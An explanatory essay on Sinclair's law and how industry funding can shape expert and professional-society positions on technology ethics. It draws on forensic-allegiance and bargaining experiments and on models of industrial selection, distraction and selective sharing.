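# Sinclair's Law: How Funding Influences Expert and Professional-Society Positions on Technology Ethics

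## What did Upton Sinclair say, and what does it claim about experts?

Sinclair's law is an informal name for the claim that people resist understanding something when their income depends on not understanding it. It comes from a remark by Upton Sinclair (1878–1968), an American novelist, journalist and political activist best known for *The Jungle* (1906), about Chicago's meatpacking plants. Critics of the technology industry have applied the remark to people who earn their living from Big Tech, a loose label for the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple.

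Many of the people who judge the conduct of technology companies also receive money from them. A professor may study online privacy on a grant from a company that sells targeted advertising, and an engineering society may publish a code of ethics while a company pays for one of the society's prizes. Both have a conflict of interest, a stake that could bias a judgment others rely on, whether or not it does. Anyone who invokes Sinclair's law against the professor is making a stronger claim, that the money has kept the professor from seeing something true.

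### The remark and its history

Sinclair had been a Socialist for most of three decades when he registered as a Democrat in 1933 to run for governor of California. The historian James Gregory (1994) describes the campaign in an introduction to Sinclair's book about it. Under the slogan "End Poverty in California" (EPIC), Sinclair promised pensions of $50 a month for elderly and disabled people, and graduated income and property taxes in place of sales taxes. He also proposed that the state take over idle factories and vacant farmland and settle 700,000 unemployed people there in cooperative colonies, which would trade with one another without cash. He won the Democratic primary in August 1934 with more than 436,000 votes. The state's major newspapers, many of them close to the conservative wing of the Republican Party, then turned on him, and in November he lost to the incumbent, Frank Merriam,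 by 879,537 votes to 1,138,620.

Sinclair wrote his account of the defeat in three weeks, and more than fifty newspapers ran it as a daily series, including some in California, where the press had covered him without sympathy. The earliest known printing of the famous sentence is in the instalment of 11 December 1934. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traces it to the *Oakland Tribune*, and Garson O'Toole (2017), in *It is difficult to get a man to understand something*, found it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* of the same day. "It is difficult to get a man to understand something," Sinclair recalled telling his audiences, "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it!" He had evidently been saying it for months, and the quotation site WIST (2020) says he made the comment regularly while campaigning. The line also appears in chapter 20 of the book, *I, candidate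 for governor*, where Sinclair (1935) aimed it at the editors and publishers who would not take his pensions and other reforms seriously.

Others had made the point before Sinclair. The populist politician William Jennings Bryan said in 1893 that it was useless to argue with a man whose opinion rested on a financial interest, and that "the only way to deal with him is to outvote him". The English writer C. E. M. Joad came closer to Sinclair's wording in *Common-Sense Theology* (1922). His character Mr. Banks complains that a parson will not admit an agnostic's arguments "because his salary depends on his not letting the agnostic refute him", and that doctors dislike psychoanalysis because its success would make them unnecessary. Banks blames the monopoly that each profession holds over its subject. Joad was writing about people whose standing rests on what they know, so his passage is a closer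 precedent for the charge against experts than Sinclair's complaint about newspapermen.

Writers have often credited the line to the journalist H. L. Mencken. The television commentator Christopher Matthews did so in 1989, in a version about a man "whose job depends on not being convinced", and the economist Paul Krugman did so in 1995 before crediting Sinclair in 2001. Quote Investigator found no evidence that Mencken wrote it. Ralph Keyes, who wrote the reference book *The Quote Verifier*, could not confirm that Sinclair had said it and doubted that he had. Keyes (2009) admitted in *Ambivalence About Google* that a Google Books search some years later found the words in the 1935 volume within seconds.

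### What the claim covers

Sinclair's sentence is about people who sincerely fail to understand something. They believe what they say when they deny it, unlike a liar or an employee who knows the truth but keeps quiet because he has decided the consequences of speaking would be too serious. The most likely mechanism for this failure is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

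This distinction matters because the remedies differ. Internal documents can expose a liar, and a promise of anonymity may encourage someone who was keeping quiet to speak. Neither does much about a person who honestly sees no problem. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether payment changes belief in this way.

Sinclair's example fits his sentence only in part. According to Gregory, the newspapers stayed fairly quiet during the primary because they suspected Sinclair would be easier to beat in November than his moderate rival, George Creel. They attacked once his huge primary vote suggested he might win. That looks more like calculation than a failure to understand. In the same book, Sinclair complained of a "campaign of lying" that big businessmen had ordered and paid for. So he thought he faced deliberate deceit as well as sincere misunderstanding, and the salary remark describes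 only the misunderstanding.

The word "understand" also implies that there is something true to understand. Mainstream economists thought the cooperative colonies in Sinclair's plan were unworkable, and so did orthodox Socialists, who had no newspaper salaries to protect. An editor who agreed with them may simply have been right. The pensions are a better case for Sinclair, because President Roosevelt announced in June 1934 that he would propose a national system of social insurance, according to the biography in VCU Libraries' *Sinclair, Upton*. To use the remark fairly against an opponent, one first has to show by other means that the disputed claim is true.

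Sinclair said "difficult", where Bryan had said "useless", so one Google engineer who criticises or defends the company's advertising business cannot settle whether Sinclair was right. Evidence for his claim would have to show that people whose income depends on a belief miss the truth more often than similar people whose income does not. Working at a technology company does not by itself create this dependence, because most jobs there do not require any particular view of privacy law. An engineer who maintains a database can think what she likes about it and still draw her pay. Income depends more plainly on such views for a lobbyist, or for an executive whose bonus rises with advertising revenue.

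Sinclair's sentence is about a salary, and the less a person's funding resembles one, the less the sentence supports suspicion of that person. An employee who loses a salary loses a livelihood, whereas a professor who loses a company's grant usually keeps the post and the pay, though the research may shrink and doctoral students may have to look for other support. The winner of a sponsored prize already has the money, so the people who still depend on the sponsor are the staff who must pay for next year's award. A donation to a conference lowers the fee for everyone who attends, including people who never notice who gave it.

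Other kinds of money can also do harm, and Sinclair thought so. In *The Brass Check* (1919), his book on American journalism, he named four ways business controlled the press. WIST's *Quotations by* page for Sinclair lists them as owning the papers, owning the owners, advertising subsidies and direct bribery. None requires a reporter to misunderstand anything, since an owner can replace the editor and an advertiser can take its business elsewhere.

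"Law" is a nickname for a campaign line that Sinclair offered without figures, and nobody has since established how strong the pattern is or what its exceptions are. Researchers do measure a related pattern called the funding effect, in which research paid for by an interested party reaches conclusions that suit that party more often than other research does. But a company can produce a funding effect by choosing researchers who already agree with it, so finding one is weak evidence that anyone's understanding has suffered.

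### Vardi's two columns

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, brought the remark to the computing profession's main magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. He is a former editor-in-chief of the magazine, which is published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership organization for people who work in computing.

In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent. *The Boston Globe* declared that computer science faced an ethics crisis, and universities hurried to set up ethics courses. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, Moshe Vardi (2019) doubted that the crisis was one of ethics or that ethics courses would solve it. He compared computing with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Car crashes now kill more than a million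 people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for a century because of safer cars, better roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. Similarly, he argued, the problem with collecting personal data for advertising was that many countries allowed it, and it was unreasonable to expect companies to give up a legal and profitable business. He concluded that computing had "a public policy crisis" and that the remedy was regulation, which the industry had lobbied against for decades.

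In January 2025, Vardi partly reversed this view in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*. He still wanted laws and regulation, but he now thought that computing had an ethics crisis as well. Over five years, he had written with growing alarm about corporate power, unethical business models and polarisation, including a 2022 column about the companies that donate to the ACM. He had not yet asked whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech. He took his standard from the opening of the ACM's Code of Ethics, which calls on computing professionals to reflect on the wider impacts of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". He thought most people would agree that working for Big Tobacco fails that test, but for technology companies his answer was "It depends". He then quoted Sinclair and concluded that Big Tech workers mostly did not seem to be asking themselves hard questions.

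Vardi presents that conclusion as a belief and cites no survey of what such workers think. The only company he examines is Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick, when, according to a *Wired* report he quotes, it skirted regulations and shrugged off safety issues. Uber is not usually counted as Big Tech, and Vardi does not list the companies he means. He writes that many Uber employees did not know about the misconduct, but that many did and stayed. If those who knew were at fault, it was for going along with misconduct they understood, which is a different failing from the one Sinclair describes and arguably a worse one.

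Two readers who replied to the column objected to it. One called it unfair and inaccurate to blame individual workers, who are often caught between their employer's expectations and their own values and have few options. The reader took Vardi to be advising workers with ethical concerns to find a job elsewhere, and replied that other industries have similar pressures. This is a good objection to Vardi's emphasis but a weaker one to Sinclair's remark, which is itself about a structural pressure. If salaries make certain things hard to see, appeals to individual conscience will not achieve much, and Vardi had a point about regulation in 2019.

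The other reply came from someone who had spent 17 years at Google and had recently moved to Meta. Having had "plenty of opportunity to think about this question", the reader objected that academics treat the companies as monocultures when people inside them hold a range of views and ambitions. The reader had found jobs there in user safety and legal compliance, and believed the companies could be improved from within. The reply also defended advertising, arguing that billions of people value the services, that broadcasting and the penny newspapers of the nineteenth century also depended on it, and that attacking this model could push good information behind paywalls.

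Sinclair's law predicts that someone in that position would defend advertising. That is a reason to check the arguments, but they may still be sound. The historical point about newspapers, for example, is easy to check, and its truth does not depend on who makes it. The same reader conceded that safety and legal work is not the easiest route to promotion. This is a small piece of testimony against interest, a statement that goes against what the speaker's income would favour, so it deserves somewhat more trust than the rest. A single reader who chose to write in is evidence only that some Big Tech workers do ask the question.

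### Organisations that take positions

Vardi was writing about employees, to whom Sinclair's word "salary" applies literally. Much of the argument about money and technology ethics instead concerns organisations, which do not understand or fail to understand things as a person does. An organisation's positions come from votes, committee drafts and staff decisions, and the people who make them often draw their salaries elsewhere. The ACM's elected officers, for example, are volunteers, many with posts at universities or companies.

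A professional society such as the ACM publishes journals, runs conferences, gives awards and sets standards of conduct for its members. Its most formal position is its code of ethics, which is written in general terms and seldom names a company. Its committees may also issue statements on a law or a technology. Awards express a position less directly, by showing members whose work the profession admires, as does putting a company's name on a prize or a conference.

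A university ethics institute employs researchers, teaches, holds events and often advises governments or companies. Its scholars usually publish in their own names and may disagree, so the institute itself may never state a view. Its appointments, its projects and the donors whose gifts it accepts are the main signs of what it stands for.

An advocacy group tries to change policy or corporate behaviour. It publishes reports, lobbies legislators, signs open letters and sometimes goes to court, and it normally takes sides openly. A donor's influence would be hardest to spot in the group's choice of campaigns, because the group can criticise one company harshly and say nothing about another.

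Silence from any of these bodies is difficult to interpret. A society may say nothing about a company because its members disagree, because it has a rule against commenting on single firms, or because its officers do not want to lose a sponsor. Only the last reason involves money, and even then the officers may understand the company's conduct very well.

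## Does being paid by one side change what an expert believes?

Clients often choose experts who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether the money changed anyone's mind. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini studied court cases in which experts for opposing sides had scored the same sex offenders on the same tests, and found that the scores tended to favour whichever side had hired the expert. In *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014), they explained that the lawyers might have picked experts who already leaned their way, or the experts might have begun to lean that way after they were hired. Only an experiment that assigned experts to sides at random could separate these two explanations.

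### An experiment on working experts

In an experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess people for the courts, to score offenders' case files. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and the rest believed the defence had.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers emailed practitioners offering free training in two risk-assessment tests, in return for scoring files a few weeks later for an out-of-state agency at $100 a file. The offer attracted 118 people from 15 states, and all but ten came back to do the scoring. A retired lawyer then spoke to them for 15 minutes, playing either a defence lawyer or a prosecutor. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor,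 he said that his office brought only a select group to trial, who were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at more work if the job went well. Everyone then received the same files from real cases. The researchers discarded the answers of four people who guessed the trick.

Scores like these have serious consequences. Twenty American states then allowed the authorities to confine some sex offenders after they had served their sentences, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, and courts relied on expert risk assessments to decide which ones.

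The two tests differ in how much judgment they require from the evaluator. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives up to 40 points for psychopathic traits, and the evaluator has to decide, for example, whether an offender is "glib". The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as age and past convictions, so evaluators have less room to disagree.

On all three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size, *d*, was 0.85. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. At that size, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence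 expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if there were no effect.

The researchers also matched each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of these pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary variation should produce so large a gap less than 3 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the effect of the hiring side, because the 3 per cent reflects the test's usual measurement error, and the experts in this study disagreed widely even with others on their own side. The blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that, on one case, prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. With that much disagreement, between a tenth and a quarter of pairs would probably have shown a six-point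 gap in the same direction even if the side had made no difference.

The supposed employer shifted the average score, but it is a poor predictor of any one expert's score. The researchers could not work out who was susceptible. Experience, speciality and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict it, and the result was not due to a few grossly biased people. Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert's scoring was biased.

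The experiment tests the effect of money only indirectly. Both groups earned the same fee, whatever scores they gave. They differed in which side they worked for, which side's short partisan briefing they received, and which client might offer them more work. Any of these could have produced the gap. No group worked for a neutral body such as a court, so the results do not show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both.

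Murrie and colleagues thought that the pull in their experiment was weak compared with real cases, where experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks or months. Trial evidence is consistent with this. Murrie's earlier study of 23 Texas trials found a gap of *d* = 1.03 on the PCL-R, according to Short's (2024) *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*. But the lawyers in those trials had also chosen their experts, which could explain the larger gap just as well.

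A professor with a technology company's grant may be under more pressure than these experts or less. A grant lasts longer than a day's scoring, and the professor may well hope to renew it. But the company may never tell the professor what it hopes to hear, whereas the lawyer made his wishes fairly clear. The experts in the study did not depend on the $400 for their living, so working for one side can apparently affect judgment even when much less is at stake than Sinclair's "salary".

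### Questions that leave room for judgment

The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, the more mechanical test. Short gives *d* = 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant differences on the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R. On the same bell-curve assumption, the prosecution expert would give the higher score 65 to 73 times in 100 on the PCL-R and 54 to 62 times in 100 on the Static-99R. The Static-99R difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

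Even a mechanical score needs interpreting. An evaluator who has scored an offender on the Static-99R must decide which group of past offenders to compare him with, and the reoffending rate that the court hears depends on that choice. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study of 109 evaluators whose score reporting differed by the side they worked for. Prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour the high-risk comparison group. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to sides, so some may have already held those views. Still, the study suggests that a rule for calculating a score does not remove bias from how evaluators interpret and report it.

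Most ethical questions about technology are closer to the PCL-R. There is no scoring manual for judging whether a consent screen is manipulative, or whether a free service is worth the privacy its users give up. If the pattern holds, a stake should affect answers to such questions more than answers to a factual one, such as how many users' records a company exposed. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments asked anyone to judge a technology company. Factual work on technology also involves a choice like that of the comparison group. A company's data collection looks mild beside a data broker's and intrusive beside a public library's, so a researcher can report accurate figures while choosing the more convenient comparison.

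### How a side changes the reading of evidence

Motivated reasoning could explain these results, or people might reach an honest view and then slant what they report to please the client. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) separated the two explanations in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by varying when people learned which side they were on.

Autor's (2006) lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* describe the experiment. In each pair of participants, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read it. They predicted what a judge would award, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award, and said what settlement they thought a neutral person would find fair. They then had 30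 minutes to agree on a settlement. The driver started with $10 in real money, and every $10,000 in the settlement moved $1 to the motorcyclist. Both paid legal fees for delay. If they failed to agree, they paid more fees and the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned their role before they read the case, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Both groups had the same incentive to bargain hard once the talks began, so they differed only in whether they had a side while reading. Those who knew their side from the start settled less often.

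*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts a series of experiments in which people playing the plaintiff in a legal case predicted awards almost twice as large as people playing the defendant did. Participants had a small reason to predict the award accurately and no obvious reason to shade the prediction. The effect also depended on when they learned their role, whereas people who only wanted to drive a hard bargain would have done so whenever they learned it. Together, these results are good evidence that the role changed what people believed. The experiments were designed around the idea that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. If this carries over to researchers, it matters whether a scholar formed a view before taking a company's money or while working on its grant.

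The bias seems to come from selective evaluation of information, according to *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997). In the earlier experiments described in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who had more background on a dispute had more self-serving ideas of a fair outcome. This is a reason to doubt that expertise protects against the bias, since experts have more information to select from. Experienced negotiators also seem to be affected. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found self-serving judgments, although Autor notes that it was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically.

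Babcock and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to remove the bias. In 1997 they gave the accident case to 98 business students, who knew their roles before reading it and whose payoffs counted towards their course grades. Some students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Without the list, plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4 per cent failed to settle. The students apparently had the unwelcome facts but gave them too little weight until they had to write them down.

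*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful because the results pointed the same way. The timing effect is probably real but smaller than the 1995 experiment suggested.

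People can also favor a side without being paid to. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues describe, students from Princeton and Dartmouth counted the fouls in a rough football game between the two universities. For each team, the other university's students counted more fouls than its own students did. Pay may therefore matter partly because it puts a person on a side, and people can also join a side in other ways, such as by campaigning against a company.

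### Seeing the bias in other people

After the forensic experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. They also asked which kinds of evaluator were most likely to be influenced by the side that hired them. Murrie told Pacific Standard that "everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them". People in the public sector named private practitioners, and experienced evaluators named beginners, although experience made no difference.

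This is the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in other people more readily than in oneself. It also appeared in the bargaining experiments. When researchers told the negotiators about the self-serving bias, the negotiators expected to find it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune. The warning did not reduce the bias or help them settle.

In surveys, forensic experts thought that willpower and introspection could correct bias, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. Experiments give little support to this. In one, by Short, 82 participants read the transcript of a police interrogation. Those who also read material from the prosecution or the defence moved towards that side in their views of the suspect's guilt and of how coercive the interrogation was. In a follow-up, 38 people all read the defence's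 material, and some also read an explanation of an expert witness's duty to the court. The explanation did not reduce the effect, though a study that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

In UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, Murrie recalled once thinking, "We really are unbiased, because we're required to be." Professional codes ask for impartiality, and most people who sign them presumably mean to comply, but that intention does little good if they cannot detect their own bias.

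A funded researcher's assurance that the money made no difference is therefore weak evidence, even when it is honest. It is not evidence of bias either, because an unbiased researcher would say the same thing. The blind spot also affects critics. A critic who is sure that company money has biased a professor's judgment, but that the critic's own commitments have had no such effect, is making the mistake that the forensic experts made about their colleagues.

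### What holds a stake in check

Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter found that strong enough evidence can limit the effect of taking a side. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl, an alleged victim of sexual abuse, and told them that either the prosecution or the defence wanted their opinion. In one version the police had questioned the child fairly well, and in the other they had used highly suggestive questions. The side influenced what the experts planned to emphasise in court when the interview was fairly sound, but experts on both sides concentrated on the flaws when it was obviously bad. The headline of Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses this finding.

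McAuliff and Arter suggest that this asymmetry arises because one serious mistake can ruin an interview, while even a good interview contains something for a defence expert to criticise. In both versions, the experts' ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality depended on the evidence, not on which side the experts were on. Their side changed what they planned to emphasise in testimony but had little effect on their judgement.

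Otzipka and Volbert (2026) found something similar in Germany, in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They gave an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. The participants received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court, and then all read the same file. All three groups rated the allegation's credibility about equally low on a scale from 0 to 100. But when they listed the evidence they had found most compelling, those working for the defence chose more points against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer.

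The two results are statistically close. The difference in evidence just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.047), while the difference in ratings just missed it (p = 0.060). The study also had fewer participants than originally planned. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that German practice may have kept the ratings low, since experts there must rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible. Earlier experiments on this kind of assessment were also inconsistent. One team shifted people's judgments with letters from opposing sides, but another team using the same letters did not.

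These experiments mostly concern people who write a report for one client. A critic who publishes under his own name also has a reputation to protect, which may counteract a financial stake. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (2017), Stefano DellaVigna and Johannes Hermle examined film reviews in media outlets whose parent companies also owned film studios. They found no bias in favour of the parent company's films. Sinclair, who had complained that whoever owned a newspaper controlled what it printed, might not have expected this result.

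Reputation is a plausible explanation. Anyone can watch the film and compare the review with dozens of others, so a critic who kept praising the owner's bad films would soon look foolish. The financial stake may also have been too small to matter, because a critic's pay hardly depends on whether one film does well. Both explanations limit how far the finding applies to other experts, and it is weak evidence about a consultant whose next contract depends on the client's satisfaction.

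Judgments about the ethics of technology are harder to check than film reviews. If an expert approves a company's plan for handling children's data, any harm may appear years later, when few people remember who approved the plan, or never become public. The expert's colleagues are better placed to notice a weak argument early, but they are a much less useful check if most of them take money from the same company.

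## How can money shape a field's positions when nobody changes their mind?

A company can shift what a field concludes without changing the judgment of anyone in it. It can pay for more work by researchers who already agree with it, fund some questions and not others, or decide who may see its data. Sinclair's remark doesn't cover these methods, because each researcher may understand the subject perfectly well. In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott treat bias in individual studies separately from effects on a whole research community, such as selection, distraction and publication bias.

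### Choosing whom to fund

Funders can influence a field by selecting whom to support, so that work they favor multiplies even though no researcher changes their mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a medical disaster. In the 1970s and 1980s, many cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and that drugs which suppressed the irregularity would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his colleagues judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to find out and cost far less.

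Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, while researchers with other views sat in the audience. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were judging the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his view, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs raised the death rate. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of patients, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

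Motivated reasoning is a poor explanation of Morganroth's position, since he recommended the same method in 1978, before he began working with the companies, as he did in 1986. Several company-funded researchers also helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. An outsider would have seen a funding effect even though each funded researcher's work would have looked much the same before and after the money arrived.

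A sceptic might still suspect the cardiologists of bending their views without noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which this could not happen. Its 20 researchers compare a drug that works 45 per cent of the time with no treatment, which works 50 per cent of the time. In each round, they run trials of whichever option they think is better. They then use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Everyone reasons correctly, and money has no effect on anyone's beliefs. But their methods differ, so the same drug looks better in one laboratory than in another.

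Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most often a productive researcher. The company funds anyone whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials. Funded researchers therefore influence their colleagues' beliefs more and pass their methods on to more newcomers. The larger the grants, the less often the community settled on the better option. The company had no effect where everyone used the same method, because it needed a variety of methods to choose from.

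Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made the problem worse, because company money had raised the output of the researchers the company favoured, which helped them qualify for public money too. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity.

The company in this simulation knows from the start how each researcher's method leans, which no real funder does. In a later simulation, the company had to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produced results that suited it. It still pulled the field towards the wrong answer, and did so more easily when methods varied more. When a second funder gave out money at random, the company needed more variation in methods to succeed.

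Both simulations leave out much of what scientists do to correct one another. No scientist in them argues that a rival's method is bad or switches to a better one, and no second company pays for the opposite result. A regulator can also insist on particular methods. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market reduce this kind of bias by narrowing the range of methods. Technology ethics has no comparable agreed test, so a company has more approaches to choose from.

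### A worked example

Suppose that 100 honest laboratories each run one study of whether an app harms its users. Fifty follow users for a year, and 60 per cent of their studies find harm. The other 50 follow users for two weeks, and 20 per cent of their studies find harm. In total, 30 long studies and 10 short ones report harm, or 40 per cent of all the studies. The app's maker then gives the short-study laboratories enough money to double their output.

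| | Long studies | Short studies | Share of all studies that report harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| Company funds the short-study laboratories | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Next 100 laboratories, funded the same way | 33 | 133 | 28% |

In the second row, the long studies still produce 30 findings of harm and the short ones now produce 20, for a total of 50 out of 150 studies. In the third row, a new generation of 100 laboratories has learned each method in proportion to the number of studies it produced, so about 33 run long studies and 67 run short ones. The same funding doubles the output of the 67, and about 47 of the 167 studies report harm. With each further generation, the share reporting harm falls closer to 20 per cent. If the company stopped paying after the first generation, the share would stay at 33 per cent, because the new laboratories would already have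 learned the short method.

No laboratory in this example has distorted a result, and each could truthfully say that the money made no difference to its findings. So a field can be biased even if every scientist in it is honest, and rules meant to protect individual integrity do little to prevent that. Holman and Bruner point out that in the heart-drug case there was "no whistle to be blown". A critic who alleges selection accuses no researcher of dishonesty, which may make the charge easier to discuss with the people it concerns.

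The example leaves open which method is better. If the app is harmful, the company has moved the literature away from the truth. If it is harmless, the long studies were wrongly finding harm and the company's money has made the literature more accurate. In both cases the literature changed because of the company's preference, not because of new evidence about the methods. A careful reviewer could undo the effect by reporting the two methods separately, since 60 per cent of the long studies still find harm. But that only works if reviewers know which difference between laboratories matters, and the cardiologists disagreed about that.

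### Sound research on the convenient question

Agenda steering is influence over which questions researchers study rather than which answers they give. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded and publicised research on the health benefits of exercise. Much of this research may be accurate, but it draws attention away from sugary drinks as a cause of obesity. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses a simple causal model to show how such accurate research can make a perfectly rational person less confident that an industry's product is to blame for a harm.

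Imagine someone who thinks it 60 per cent likely that sugary drinks cause obesity and 40 per cent likely that inactivity does. If they learn for certain that obesity is rising, they should raise both figures, to about 77 and 52 per cent, because each cause would help to explain the rise. If good research then establishes that inactivity does cause obesity, they should lower the figure for sugary drinks to about 63 per cent, because inactivity already explains some of the rise. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

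The person has made no mistake, and if sugary drinks are a cause, a belief of 63 per cent still favours the right answer. The harm is that a company that pays for a great deal of research on inactivity, while studies of its own product stay scarce, can keep the public at 63 per cent when the full evidence would have taken it much higher. The calculation also depends on assumptions that may not hold. O'Connor and Freeborn treat the two causes as independent and as the only ones, and they acknowledge that real causes might go together, as they would if inactive people also drank more soda. Their figures show the direction of the effect but do not estimate its size.

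Research on how users behave often suits technology companies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such studies are worth doing, but they treat misinformation as a problem of what users choose to share and reveal little about how a platform's design spreads it. The same team later found a similar skew in prominent social media research.

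Unlike motivated reasoning, which leads people to wrong answers, agenda steering can leave awkward questions unasked even when researchers answer correctly every question they are given. No single paper reveals this gap, so an outsider would have to list the questions that regulators or users want answered and check which ones funded researchers seldom take up.

### Real results, selectively shared

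A company can also influence opinion without paying for any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who tells policymakers only about genuine results by independent scientists. The tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking inspired the model. Its scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though they do not know at first that it is better. They test whichever treatment they favour, share their results, and usually come to agree on the new one.

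The policymakers do no experiments. They begin sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists, but they also hear from the propagandist, who collects every result that makes the new treatment look worse. Small trials often produce such results by chance. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and each scientist tries it on ten patients, about a quarter of the trials will show fewer than five successes. If 20 scientists are testing it, the propagandist can expect about five such trials in every round. With 1,000 patients per trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would show the treatment succeeding less than half the time.

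In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist was less effective when policymakers listened to more scientists, when the new treatment had a bigger advantage, and when each study was larger. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist if policymakers kept listening to the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from.

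Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run honest experiments and publish only the convenient results. This worked best when the propagandist split the budget into the smallest possible studies, because a large study would probably have pointed to the truth and produced nothing convenient to publish. But passing on other people's results was often more effective, especially in a large scientific community working on a hard problem. Doing so also costs less, and critics cannot dismiss the results as company research.

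The policymakers in the model don't take into account that all the propagandist's results point the same way, and they can count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues ruled out double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the overall pattern remained. Real policymakers who know that a lobbyist picked the studies could discount them, and many presumably do. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone cannot show that the tobacco campaign worked this way, and they rely on the historical record for that.

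An outsider could detect selective sharing by comparing the studies a company cites with everything published on the subject. Selective sharing differs from motivated reasoning because the people it misleads have no stake in the answer and reason correctly from a biased sample.

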